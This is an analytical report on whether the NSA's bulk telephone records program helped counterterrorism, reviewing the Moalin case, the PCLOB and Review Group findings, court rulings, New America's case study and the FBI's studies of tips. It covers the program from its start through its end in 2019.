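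New America's researchers found in court records that about two months passed between the NSA's tip and the wiretap, and they argued that this undercut the claim that the program helped the FBI move quickly. The FBI may have spent some of that time identifying Moalin and preparing an application to the court, but the delay suggests that waiting a week or two for a telephone company to answer would not have ruined the case.

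The government may also have had another way to find Moalin. Two days before the trial, prosecutors gave the defense an email in which someone at the FBI told the linguist monitoring Moalin's calls that the FBI had "just heard from another agency" that Ayrow had tried to call Moalin but the call had not gone through. The wiretap would presumably not have picked up an unconnected call, so the other agency was probably monitoring Ayrow's communications in some other way. The email was written after the wiretap began, so it cannot show what that agency would have found in October 2007. But surveillance of Ayrow could have revealed that he was talking to someone in San Diego.

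PCLOB wrote in its summary that the FBI "may have discovered" Moalin without the program. Emptywheel's *Are Even the Basaaly Moalin Claims Falling Apart Now?* (2014) goes further, suggesting that this wording could mean the FBI did discover him without it, perhaps through an investigation of the hawala. The post also reports that the Justice Department left Moalin out of the successes it listed when defending the program in three lawsuits. That omission is odd if officials considered the case their best example, but it could have other explanations, including his pending appeal. The post offers no direct evidence that the FBI found him independently.

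The tip prompted the investigation, and there is a reasonable chance that the FBI would not have investigated Moalin again that autumn without it. It is still unclear whether agents would have reached him eventually, or could have reached him by requesting far fewer records.

### What the appeals court decided in 2020

The government did not tell Moalin before his trial that it had used his telephone records. He learned of it when officials began citing his case to defend the program, and the defendants then asked for a new trial. The district court refused, and they appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A three-judge panel ruled unanimously in September 2020, almost five years after the program ended (Setzer, 2020, *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*).

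The Ninth Circuit held that the program was illegal. Section 215 required the government to show reasonable grounds for believing that records were relevant to an authorized investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because contact chaining worked only with a very large collection. It added that Moalin's records, at least, had turned out to be relevant. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the requirement would limit nothing if every record counted as relevant to terrorism investigations in general, and that Congress had told the government to show relevance before it collected records, not after a search had found something useful.

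Moalin also argued that the program violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In 1979 the Supreme Court had ruled that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the telephone company. The Ninth Circuit saw strong reasons to doubt that this ruling covered years of records from millions of people. Police in the 1979 case had recorded one man's dialing for a few days at most. The judges said Moalin's argument had "considerable force" but did not decide whether the program violated the Fourth Amendment, because doing so would not have changed the outcome for him.

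The judges upheld all the convictions. After reading the classified wiretap application, they agreed with the government that the telephone records had not been necessary to justify the wiretap, so the wiretap evidence did not depend on the illegal collection. The court wrote that if public statements by officials had "created a contrary impression," that impression was inconsistent with the classified record.

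emptywheel's *Basaaly Moalin Wins His Appeal But Gets Nothing* (2020) describes this as a finding that the government "had been lying" about how central the program was to identifying him. The judges did not accuse anyone of lying, and they were deciding whether illegally collected records had tainted the trial evidence, not how the FBI first came across Moalin. Under the rule they applied, evidence is not tainted merely because investigators would not have found it without an earlier illegal act. The NSA's tip could have led the FBI to look at Moalin again, and agents could then have gathered enough other evidence to justify the wiretap.

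Even on this narrower reading, the ruling weakens the account officials gave Congress. Joyce said the telephone tip led to a name, then a wiretap, and then the convictions, which made it seem that the whole case depended on the program. The judges found that the wiretap application would have been valid without the telephone records.

The government also had reason to emphasize the tip when it defended the program in Congress and to downplay it when it defended the convictions in court, where a large role for the telephone records could have put the wiretap evidence at risk. Both statements could be true, since a tip can start an investigation without supporting a later warrant, but they give very different impressions of the program's importance.

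The defense has never been able to test either version. Its lawyers had security clearances but could not see the wiretap application. Dratel still maintains that the government relied on the NSA's information to obtain the warrant. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in February 2025. Dratel petitioned the Supreme Court later that year, arguing that the law did not permit judges to review such evidence without the defense. By then, Moalin had finished the prison part of his sentence.

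### The four cases compared

In all three cases that officials connected with a planned attack, the FBI knew whom it was investigating before the telephone program produced anything. Section 702 supplied the first lead on Zazi and Ouazzani, and investigators found Headley without the telephone records. The telephone program supplied the first lead only on Moalin, who was not planning an attack. In the last column of the table, "needed" means that the result would probably not have happened without the telephone program.

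| Case | Was there a plot? | Did the telephone program contribute? | Was it needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zazi, New York subway | Yes. Agents found bomb components, and he pleaded guilty. | Slightly. It supplied a new number for a suspect the FBI already knew. | No. Other methods uncovered and disrupted the plot. |
| Headley, Danish newspaper | Yes, against the newspaper. The Mumbai attacks had already taken place. | Slightly. It confirmed calls the FBI had already traced. | No evidence that it was. |
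| Ouazzani, New York Stock Exchange | Doubtful. Others had begun to discuss one, but he was convicted of financial crimes and supporting al-Qaeda. | Slightly. It repeated connections the FBI had found independently. | No evidence that it was. |
| Moalin, San Diego | No. He sent money to al-Shabaab. | Yes. Its tip led the FBI to reopen his case. | Possibly. The FBI might have found him anyway, perhaps later. |

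## What reviewers with classified access found about the telephone program

By the NSA's count, the telephone program contributed to twelve cases, including the four made public. Officials kept the details of the other eight classified, so the public has had to rely on the few outsiders who could read the files. Two groups of these outsiders published their conclusions. The President's Review Group, a panel of five experts whom President Obama appointed after the leaks, reported in December 2013. PCLOB followed on January 23, 2014, with a much fuller account of individual cases.

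### How PCLOB tested the twelve cases

On June 12, 2013, the day Alexander told Congress about "dozens" of events, thirteen senators from both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate. The board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, had taken office only two weeks before the senators wrote. The other four members worked part-time, and the board had only two permanent employees.

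The board had good access to classified material. Besides receiving the briefings and court opinions mentioned earlier, its members read inspectors general's reports and other classified documents on how well the program worked, and the agencies answered their follow-up questions. Before publishing, the board sent the agencies its draft account of the program's effectiveness, without the conclusions, and asked them to check that the facts were correct and complete. This gave the agencies a chance to point out any success the board had missed.

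For each of the twelve cases, the board determined what the telephone records had accomplished and compared it with what a targeted request to the phone company could have produced. It then weighed any added value against the harm to privacy.

The board put the burden of proof on the government. It followed the 9/11 Commission, which had said that to keep a power, the executive branch should have to explain that it "actually materially enhances security." A case in which the program's effect was unclear therefore did not count in the government's favor.

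Targeted requests could also be broader and faster than they first appear. At least one phone company had been able to answer a single FBI request with a suspect's "community of interest," meaning the contacts of his contacts. From 2003 to January 2008, phone company employees worked inside an FBI office, where they searched their companies' records as requests came in. Drug investigators reportedly had a similar arrangement with one company whose records went back 26 years. But each request covered only one company's records, and the FBI's arrangement ended before the investigations of Zazi, Headley and Ouazzani. These examples show that the government could have set up a system for fast targeted searches, but not that agents had one in 2009.

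### What the board found

PCLOB sorted the twelve cases by seven kinds of value that a program like this might provide.

| Kind of value | Cases | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Negative results, showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no telephone link to the United States | 5 | They helped investigators concentrate on other threats. |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 | In nearly every case the FBI obtained the same information independently. |
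| Helping to rank urgent leads quickly | 4 | None of the information contributed to disrupting an attack. |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | This was Moalin, and the board called the contribution arguable. |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 | |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | |

The counts add up to seventeen because one case could fall into several categories. Five of the twelve were negative results. The other seven were the four public cases and three secret ones, in which the NSA's information only repeated or supported what the FBI had learned by other means.

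The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. It also knew of no instance in which the program had directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, whom the FBI might have found anyway.

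The board did not define "concrete difference," but its treatment of the cases shows that it meant something close to a contribution without which the outcome would have been different. It did not count cases in which the program only confirmed a connection that agents had already traced.

The main finding is narrower than it sounds when people quote it without its qualifications. It covers only threats to the United States, which excludes plots confined to other countries and Moalin's support for a militant group in Somalia. It also covers only outcomes, so the program may still have saved investigators time. The seven years began in 2006 and exclude the earlier period when the NSA collected records without the surveillance court's approval.

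The records did give investigators new information in a few cases, including Medunjanin's number. The board saw "little indication" that a targeted request could not have produced the same result in these cases. This is a weaker claim than saying that a targeted request would have produced it.

Although the board examined only twelve cases, the intelligence agencies had picked them as successes while defending the program, so a decisive case would very probably have been among them. The main reason for doubt is that, as Alexander admitted, the agencies had not kept good track of what resulted from their leads. They could easily have lost sight of small contributions, but it is less likely that everyone at the NSA and the FBI forgot a telephone number that had stopped an attack.

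The board found that the program had some value, though minimal, mostly from extra leads about the contacts of known suspects and from negative results. It acknowledged that ruling out an American connection could matter a good deal in an emergency, when investigators had to decide quickly where to send people. But it questioned whether helping in cases that posed no threat to the United States justified collecting nearly everyone's telephone records. That is a judgment about what the benefit is worth, and someone could accept all the facts the board reported and still disagree with it.

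The five negative results also seem to conflict with Alexander's statement that all twelve telephone cases were among the thirteen with a "homeland nexus." According to PCLOB, the records in those five cases helped investigators rule out an American connection to a foreign plot. Both statements could be true if the NSA counted suspected connections, or connections that did not involve telephone calls. If it counted suspected ones, at most seven of the telephone cases had a confirmed link to the United States.

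The board called it a paradox that telephone records can show whom a person loves, consults and works with, yet years of them had hardly helped the NSA find unknown terrorists. This was partly because analysts began with known suspects, whose contacts the FBI was usually already tracing. The board also cited a 2008 National Research Council study, which concluded that automated data analysis was very good at detecting consumer fraud but could not easily be applied to detecting terrorist attacks. The study only partly supports the board's finding, because contact chaining from a suspicious number is a more limited technique than searching a whole population's records for suspicious patterns.

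### The President's Review Group

The President's Review Group had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It wrote that the information from the program "was not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained it in time with conventional Section 215 orders, which cover particular records. It also noted that the NSA believed the program had helped prevent possible attacks on at least a few occasions.

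The group did not discuss individual cases, so readers cannot check its reasoning as they can some of PCLOB's. The agreement between two separate panels is still useful, but both relied on information from the same agencies and would have shared any gaps in it.

According to the group, the NSA searched for 288 seeds in 2012 and sent the FBI twelve tips that called for further investigation. The twelve success stories are separate from these tips and came from several years of the program.

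The group was more skeptical than PCLOB about negative results. It noted that the program captured only some of the records of only a few telephone companies. A search that found no American contact might therefore have missed one whose calls were not in the database.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of every 100 foreign suspects have a telephone contact in the United States, and that the database contains evidence of half of those contacts. Searches would identify 10 of the suspects with contacts and return nothing for the other 90, of whom 10 also have one. A negative result would therefore reduce the chance of a contact from 20 percent to about 11 percent. If the database contained evidence of 95 percent of contacts, a negative result would reduce the chance to about 1 percent. Officials who drew "peace of mind" from the searches needed to know what share of contacts the database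 covered.

Defenders of the program can also cite the gaps, since a more complete database might have produced better results. But that argument would support a larger program than the one the NSA was running.

The finding surprised people who had heard the officials' claims. Just Security, a website on national security law, reported that a congressional intelligence official had called it stunning and told NBC News, "That was the ballgame." But the senior members of the House and Senate intelligence committees issued a joint statement on December 20 strongly disagreeing with the group's recommendations.

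Michael Morell, a member of the group and former deputy director of the CIA, also thought people had misread the group's findings. He wrote in *The Washington Post* that a program could be important to national security even if it had not yet been essential to preventing an attack. In the text reproduced in Hot Air's *Correcting the record on NSA review* (2013), he argued that the telephone program "needs to be successful only once to be invaluable" and would probably have prevented the attacks of September 11, 2001.

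Morell's claim about September 11 is compatible with the group's finding, because the finding concerned the years since the program began and the attack came earlier. The claim still needs evidence of its own. *A Critique of the Recommendations*, a paper by the Center for Security Policy, says Morell contradicted the finding. The center is a Washington think tank that opposed the group's proposals.

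### Whether the program would have prevented September 11

Officials had been making the same claim to Congress and the courts for years. It rests on the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but it did not know his number or that he was in San Diego. With a database of American telephone records, an analyst could have searched for the safe house's number and found the one in San Diego. The FBI might then have found al-Mihdhar and, through him, some of the other hijackers.

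PCLOB rejected this argument for two reasons. One was that the agencies already had enough information to find al-Mihdhar. By early 2000 the CIA knew about him and knew he had a U.S. visa, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. In San Diego he lived with a longtime FBI informant. He left the country in June 2000 and was able to return the following year, when the agencies missed four more opportunities to look for him.

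The other reason was that the government didn't need the whole country's records to find the San Diego number. The NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of any calls to or from it.

The board's first reason is weaker than it looks, because one more chance to find someone could still be useful after agencies have missed several. The second is better because it identifies a less intrusive way to get the same lead. It depends on someone having thought to make the request, but an analyst would also have had to think of searching the NSA's database for the number. In either case, the FBI would then have had to recognize the lead's importance and act on it in time.

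Morell's "likely" therefore depends on agencies handling this lead better than they had handled several others. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, made a more modest claim in June 2013, telling Congress that the program would have given investigators an "opportunity" to prevent the attacks.

### The dissents of Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook

PCLOB voted three to two to recommend that the government end the program. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had access to the same files as the majority, and neither named a case in which the telephone records had changed the outcome. They objected mainly to how the majority had judged the program's value and legality.

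Brand wrote that the test of the program's value "cannot be simply whether it has already been the key factor" in thwarting an unknown attack. She thought the main benefit was having the records ready when a large plot emerged, so that analysts could quickly search across several companies for connections and avoid wasting time on false leads. She cited the September 11 argument as evidence that this could happen. She was willing to replace the program with an adequate alternative, and wanted regular formal reviews of whether newer tools had reduced its value.

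The majority's report disputed the idea that the program was a kind of insurance. It noted that the program had given no advance warning of the New York subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010. The majority saw little reason to expect a program with such a limited record to provide significant value later.

But the majority conceded that if the effects on privacy and civil liberties were minor, the government's evidence might justify keeping the program in case it helped in the future. Brand thought the actual effects were small, because the NSA received numbers without names and no one ever looked at the vast majority of the records. The majority thought the harm began with collection, because people who know that the government has a record of all their calls may be less willing to contact a reporter or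 an advocacy group, whether or not anyone looks at the record. The members would have disagreed about this even if all five had given the program the same credit in each of the twelve cases.

Cook's position was closer to the majority's. She agreed that the executive branch had not yet shown that the program, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy. But she thought the board treated preventing a specific attack as the most important measure of success, and possibly the only one. She argued that a program could also be valuable if it helped investigators focus on the most dangerous suspects, understand their adversaries, check intelligence from other sources or obtain "peace of mind."

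This criticism is not entirely fair to the majority, which counted negative results, confirmation and the ranking of leads separately and reported how often each occurred. However, the majority gave confirmation very little credit. An agent who hears of the same connection from two independent sources has better reason to act on it, even if the second source tells him nothing new. The majority could reply that agents could usually get such confirmation from a targeted request too.

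Cook also used the argument about alternatives in the program's favor. If the government could do nearly everything the program did with its other powers, she asked, how much additional harm did the program cause? But two methods can produce the same lead and cause very different amounts of harm. A request for Zazi's call records would have covered Zazi and the people he called, whereas the program covered most of the country.

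She recommended that the agencies develop measures of their programs' value and apply those measures periodically. Congress and the public would then have better evidence than a list of thwarted attacks.

Despite their split vote, all five members wanted the NSA to stop following the third hop and to keep records for three years instead of five while the program continued. These changes, which even the program's strongest defender on the board supported, would remove part of what made it broader and deeper than ordinary requests. The NSA's general counsel had testified that three years would probably capture the greatest value, and Brand wrote that the changes to the program would not sacrifice its operational usefulness.

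### Why two judges disagreed about whether the program worked

Two federal judges had already considered the question in December 2013. In *Klayman v. Obama*, Richard Leon ruled in Washington on December 16 that the program probably violated the Fourth Amendment. Eleven days later, in New York, William Pauley upheld it and dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The judges did not have the classified files that PCLOB was reading, and relied largely on sworn statements from the same FBI and NSA officials, who cited the Zazi, Headley and Ouazzani cases.

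Cohen and Wolf's *Court Holds NSA Phone Metadata Collection Likely Violates 4th Amendment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Leon wrote of an "utter lack of evidence" that an attack had ever been prevented because searching the NSA's database was faster than other methods. In the government's examples, investigators had found the terrorist activity by other means before they used the telephone records. Quimbee's *Klayman v. Obama*, a summary for law students, adds that FBI official Robert Holley conceded the program only sometimes produced information earlier than other methods.

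Pauley thought nobody could seriously dispute that the program was effective. He accepted the officials' examples as successes and agreed that the program could have helped locate al-Mihdhar before September 11. He reasoned that the NSA could be confident of finding the important connections only if it had all the records.

Part of the difference was legal. Pauley held that the Supreme Court's 1979 decision on dialed numbers controlled the case, so collecting the records was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and he did not have to decide whether the program worked well enough to be reasonable. Leon thought that telephone use and surveillance had changed too much for the old decision to apply. He treated the collection as a search, so he had to ask whether it was reasonable. *Unpacking the Klayman decision that may end bulk metadata collection*, an article from IAPP, an association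 of privacy professionals, explains that this meant considering how effectively the program met the government's needs. The lack of examples then counted against the government.

This explains why effectiveness mattered more to Leon's ruling. The judges also assessed the same examples differently because they had different ideas of what it means for a program to work. For Pauley, it was enough that the records had contributed to real terrorism investigations. Leon wanted evidence that they had helped in time, in a way that other methods could not have. The discovery of Medunjanin's number met Pauley's standard, because the program supplied a new number for a conspirator in a serious plot, but it did not meet Leon's, because nothing suggested that the number had helped to stop the attack.

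Pauley had a reasonable objection to judging the program by its public examples. Each one reveals something about how the NSA works, so officials may have kept the best ones secret. Leon could not rule this out from the evidence he had. A month later, PCLOB was able to check the twelve cases on the government's list, and it found none of the eight unpublished ones stronger than Moalin's.

That undermines the use of those investigations as evidence that the government needed to collect the records in bulk. It does not prove Pauley wrong in his own sense of the word, since the program had contributed to investigations. Leon's standard was also narrower than PCLOB's. The government had justified the program to him mainly by its speed, so he concentrated on urgent cases, while the board also considered whether older records or additional hops had produced anything useful.

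In 2015, appeals courts set both rulings aside without deciding whether the program worked. One held that the plaintiffs in Leon's case had not adequately shown that the NSA had collected their records. The other held that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

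## Where terrorism cases began and what the program's leads produced

Reviewers examined twelve telephone cases that officials had chosen as successes. This was a fair test of the officials' claims, but it could not show how often terrorism investigations began in some other way, or how many of the NSA's leads produced nothing. Researchers at New America took up the question of origins in January 2014, working back from known terrorism suspects to what had first drawn the authorities' attention. The FBI had already followed NSA tips forward to see what came of them.

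### How investigators found 225 suspects

The researchers, led by the journalist Peter Bergen, compiled a database of 225 people whom al-Qaeda or a like-minded group had recruited or inspired. All were Americans or people in the United States whom the authorities had indicted or convicted since September 11, 2001, or who had died before being charged. The database left out people who were acquitted, people who faced only lesser charges with no demonstrable link to terrorism, and supporters of groups that do not target the United States, such as Hamas.

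For each person, the researchers read court records and news reports, then noted which method had started the investigation or played the key role in it.

| What began the investigation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from the suspect's family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, the FBI or others, but not the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
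| Routine law enforcement | 12 | 5.3% |
| The suspect publicized his own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
| Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| Telephone records program | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |
| Nobody stopped the suspect before a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |

The first six rows cover what New America called traditional methods, which together account for 134 people, or 60 percent. NSA surveillance of every kind accounts for 17 people, or just under 8 percent. The four people in the telephone program's row are Moalin and his three co-defendants, all from a single fundraising case.

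The 17 people belonged to eight cases. Four were the cases that officials had declassified in 2013 and publicly claimed as successes. In a fifth, the government admitted in court that it had used Section 702 to investigate two Uzbek nationals, Jamshid Muhtorov and Bakhtiyor Jumaev, whom it accused of supporting an Uzbek terrorist group. The researchers included the other three because anonymous officials had connected them with NSA surveillance.

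New America's coding favored the NSA in at least two cases. It put Zazi and his two partners in the Section 702 row, although a senior counterterrorism official had told the researchers that British intelligence started the case. In April 2009 a British operation had revealed that the email address Zazi later wrote to belonged to an al-Qaeda figure. The British told the Americans, who began monitoring the address under Section 702. New America put Headley in the same row, although ProPublica had traced the investigation of him to his plans to meet two extremists whom the British were already watching. Without these four people, the NSA's total would fall from 17 to 13, or about 6 percent of the people in the study.

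Given the British tip, the government might also have been able to intercept Zazi's message with a traditional warrant instead of Section 702. New America argued that knowing the address belonged to an al-Qaeda associate would have been enough for a warrant, and American agencies had about five months to get one before Zazi wrote in September. The interception still mattered a great deal, because someone had to be reading the account at that time.

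### Criticism of the sample

The editor in chief of Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the study "fatally flawed" on January 23, 2014, the day PCLOB published its report on the telephone program. Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objected to the people the researchers had chosen, their reliance on criminal cases, their focus on how investigations began, and the dates of the cases.

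His objection to the sample was that the NSA is a foreign intelligence agency and Section 702 prohibits it from targeting Americans, so looking for its successes mainly among Americans would miss most of them. The officials' list supports him, since 41 of the 54 events had no American connection and the database could hardly have included them. The objection is much weaker for the telephone program, whose purpose was to find people in the United States who were in contact with foreign terrorists. If the program had often succeeded, some of those people should have appeared among the 225.

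Wittes also pointed out that a successful NSA operation might disrupt something overseas without leading to an American indictment. He compared the study to judging a fire department by its appearances in arson trials. This is another good reason not to use the study to measure the NSA's work as a whole. However, New America was responding to officials' public claims that the programs stopped terrorists, and checking arrests is a reasonable way to test those claims. By the officials' own count, 50 of the 54 events had led to arrests or detentions, though many of these must have been abroad.

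He noted that the 225 people were involved in only 105 separate incidents, 24 of which took place before 2006, when the telephone program moved to Section 215. More took place before Congress created Section 702 in 2008. He conceded that this was not devastating, because the NSA had been doing similar collection under other authority. The NSA's share is 7.6 percent whether counted by incident (eight of 105) or by person (17 of 225). Excluding the 24 older incidents would raise the share of incidents to only about 10 percent, even if all eight NSA cases came after the start of 2006.

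His objection to counting only the start of an investigation is more serious, because information can also be valuable later. For example, after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, it would have been useful to search the bombers' telephone numbers for overseas contacts, even though investigators already knew who the bombers were. Such a search could help show whether a foreign group was involved and whether accomplices were still at large. The study would not count this as a contribution by the NSA unless it became the key to the case. PCLOB's review largely supplies the missing evidence for the telephone program, because the board looked for value at every stage and found little. New America had no comparable evidence about how Section 702 helped in the later stages of investigations.

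### What if the unclear cases all began with the NSA?

The government tries to keep the NSA's role out of court. Wittes explained that prosecutors normally present evidence the FBI has gathered, even when an NSA tip led the bureau to look for it. A researcher reading the court file could therefore credit the FBI or an informant with a case that the NSA began.

New America acknowledged the limits of public records, noting that the Drug Enforcement Administration had trained some agents to hide the role of a unit that used metadata to start cases. But the researchers thought officials were unlikely to conceal major successes while fighting to save the programs. Chong (2014), in an earlier Lawfare article, *"Overblown" and "Misleading"?*, observed that the researchers mentioned these limits only briefly before dismissing them.

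Their reply is persuasive about the telephone program, since officials had every reason to present its best case and chose Moalin's. It is less persuasive about Section 702, which was in less political danger. The researchers themselves had found three possible NSA cases that the government had not publicly claimed. In at least 48 of the 225 cases, the government used evidence in court from a traditional surveillance warrant, which requires a judge to approve the individual target. The public record does not show at what stage of the investigation agents got the warrant, or whether an NSA tip helped them get it.

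Documents published later show surveillance that a court file might not reveal. The Intercept (2017) published an NSA slide about a suspect named Kurbanov. The agency had captured his Skype conversations from October 2012 to April 2013 through PRISM, the part of Section 702 that collects from internet companies. The FBI was investigating him with undercover informants at roughly the same time. The slide does not establish whether the surveillance or the use of informants came first. Still, it undermines New America's suggestion that the use of informants in 23 of the 62 unclear cases points to a limited role for the NSA, because the FBI can send in an informant after an NSA tip.

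Recalculating the shares with the cases of hidden origin credited to the NSA would help show how much those origins could matter.

| Treatment of the 62 unclear cases | Began with the NSA | Began with traditional methods |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as unclear, as published | 17 of 225 (8%) | 134 of 225 (60%) |
| Left out | 17 of 163 (10%) | 134 of 163 (82%) |
| The 23 with informants counted as traditional, the other 39 as NSA | 56 of 225 (25%) | 157 of 225 (70%) |
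| All counted as NSA | 79 of 225 (35%) | 134 of 225 (60%) |

The main finding, that traditional methods began most of the investigations, holds even if the NSA began every unclear case. But that assumption raises the NSA's share from 8 percent to 35 percent, and a source that began a third of all terrorism investigations would be very important. The description of the NSA's contribution as "minimal" therefore depends heavily on how the unclear cases began.

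The recalculation also leaves the 134 apparently traditional cases unchanged, though some of them may be misclassified for the reason Wittes gave. If the NSA had secretly begun 22 of them as well as all 62 unclear cases, traditional methods would no longer account for a majority. If it had begun 28 of them, more than a fifth, along with all the unclear cases, it would have started more cases than traditional methods did.

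The officials' list makes such a large hidden total unlikely. It included only 13 cases with an American connection, even though it counted any contribution by either program. Even if all 13 were among the 105 incidents and the NSA had started all 13 investigations, they would make up only about 12 percent of the total. That is a much better guide than 35 percent, though the true share could be higher than 12 percent because the agencies were still finding missed cases as they compiled the list, and the NSA also collects intelligence outside these two programs.

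PCLOB, which had access to the files, found only one case in which the telephone program had arguably identified an unknown suspect, and New America had found the same case from public records. The public evidence on Section 702 is harder to interpret. An analysis submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2014, also based on public records, found the case for bulk telephone collection unconvincing but found "little question" that Section 702 was effective.

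### What happened to the tips sent after 2001

A list of terrorism cases omits the tips that never led to a case, but agents had to investigate those too. Any judgment of whether a program is worth having should include the cost of that work. *Secret without Reason and Costly without Accomplishment* (2014), by political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart, treats the telephone program as one part of a "massive 9/11-induced effort to catch terrorists" whose spending and results both needed to be examined.

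The best evidence on wasted leads comes from STELLAR WIND, the NSA program that President Bush authorized on October 4, 2001. Both later programs developed from it, since it collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk as well as the content of international communications. The NSA sent the resulting tips to the FBI, which called them "tippers".

While the program was still running, Bergman, Lichtblau and colleagues (2006) reported in *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends*, a *New York Times* article, that thousands of the program's tips had led to dead ends or innocent Americans. FBI officials had repeatedly complained to the NSA that its unfiltered information was swamping investigators.

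In early 2006 the FBI carried out two statistical studies of the tips. Both asked what percentage had made a "significant" contribution to identifying terrorists or terrorist activity in the United States. A tip qualified if it led to any of three results:

- the identification of a terrorist;
- the deportation of a suspected terrorist;
- the recruitment of a source who could report on terrorists.

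A classified report by the Inspectors General (2009) of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the results of two studies of the program's leads. One study took a sample of the tips sent between about October 2001 and December 2005 and found that 1.2 percent were significant. The other reviewed every lead in a group sent between August 2004 and January 2006 and found none that were significant. The government released a censored version of the report in 2015 after *The New York Times* sued for it.

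The government blacked out the number of tips and parts of their description, so readers can't tell how many successes the 1.2 percent represents or how much of it came from telephone records. If the two studies covered the same kind of tip, any significant tips in the sample probably came from the first three years.

The test was moderately strict. It did not count negative results, which some officials valued highly. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the program began, told the Inspectors General that it had helped show there were fewer terrorist cells inside the United States than people had feared. But a tip could count as significant even if the FBI would have found the same person without it. The deportation of someone who was only a suspect also counted.

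Most tips about terrorism lead nowhere, whatever their source, so the 1.2 percent figure should be compared with the rate for ordinary tips. Johnson reported in *IG Says FBI Terrorism Tracking System Better, But Still Needs To Improve* that the FBI's main tracking system stored 108,000 threats and suspicious incidents between July 2004 and November 2007. Agents opened 600 criminal investigations as a result, a rate of about 0.6 percent, and opening an investigation is an easier standard to meet than identifying a terrorist. By this rough comparison, the NSA's tips in the first study were no worse than ordinary ones and may have been better. The second study's result of zero is harder to defend, and ordinary tips do not require the government to collect the telephone records of people nobody suspects.

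Robert Mueller, the FBI's director at the time, told the Inspectors General that a low success rate was not enough reason for him to dismiss a program. That is reasonable, because one tip that stops a massacre could justify many dead ends. But dead ends still take time. If each tip took an agent two days to check (an invented figure), a thousand tips would take 2,000 working days. At a success rate of 1.2 percent, they would yield twelve significant contributions, or one for every 167 working days. Whether that is a good use of an agent's time depends on what else the agent could have been doing, and the FBI's studies did not compare the two.

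The studies also contained no explicit conclusion about whether the program was useful. The FBI's leaders concluded that it was "of value", based partly on the 1.2 percent figure. Nobody appears to have decided beforehand what percentage would be too low, so almost any result above zero could have supported the same conclusion.

The reviewers conducted about 200 interviews and had access to an FBI database of the leads. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the program had value in some investigations but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Agents tended to support it as one tool among many, though some complained that the reports contained too little information about the foreigners suspected of terrorism. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from different agencies, called the program useful but could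 not recall specific examples of information they could act on.

The Inspectors General also found that people at different agencies kept citing the same few successes, and that only the FBI had a systematic way to track how it used the program's reports. So the agencies had known since 2009 that they could not properly document the value of this kind of surveillance. Four years later, they had to search old cases to produce the figure of 54.

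### The narrower program of 2015 to 2019

Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the telephone companies. Once the surveillance court had approved a particular suspicious number, the NSA could request the records connected to it, out to two hops instead of three. Critics of the bulk program had long argued for something close to this.

The new program produced very little. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified Study Demonstrates Uselessness of NSA's Phone Metadata Program* (2020) reports that a study by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, declassified in February 2020, put the program's cost at $100 million. According to Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (2020), the NSA wrote fifteen intelligence reports that cited the records, and only two of them gave the FBI unique information. After one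 of these, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other contained new information about a telephone number that American authorities already knew, and it led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

That works out to nearly $7 million per report, $50 million per report with unique information, and $100 million for the one investigation. News coverage called the investigation "significant", but the board did not credit it with stopping an attack in its published findings. Techdirt's *NSA Blew $100 Million On Phone Records Over Five Years* counted "exactly one usable lead", which slightly understates the results, since the FBI also used the other report to check someone and rule him out.

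These figures are much more informative than the number 54. An official using the 2013 standard could have said that the program contributed to fifteen intelligence reports. The board also established how many of those reports gave the FBI new information and what the FBI did with it, which reduced the count from fifteen to two and then to one.

### Why the program ended

The NSA suspended the program in early 2019 over what Setzer describes as compliance concerns. Telephone companies had been sending the agency some records it had no authority to receive, and in 2018 it had begun deleting everything it had collected under the program since 2015. The legal authority did not expire until March 15, 2020.

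The NSA stopped the program while it still had the power to continue, which is good evidence that the program was no longer worth running. Intelligence agencies have little reason to give up a tool they consider essential, and the NSA had vigorously defended the earlier version. But the program may still have been somewhat useful, because the agency also had to weigh its $100 million cost and repeated legal problems.

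The results from 2015 to 2019 also do not settle how useful the bulk program had been. Landau and Lubin (2020), who studied whether Congress should renew the law, found that terrorists had moved from ordinary calls and text messages to internet-based services. Telephone records would therefore have become less valuable, however well the NSA used them, while Section 702, which can reach internet communications, became more valuable. This shift may explain much of the later program's poor record. It explains the bulk program's poor record between 2006 and 2013 less convincingly, because several of the suspects in the officials' examples were still making telephone calls then.

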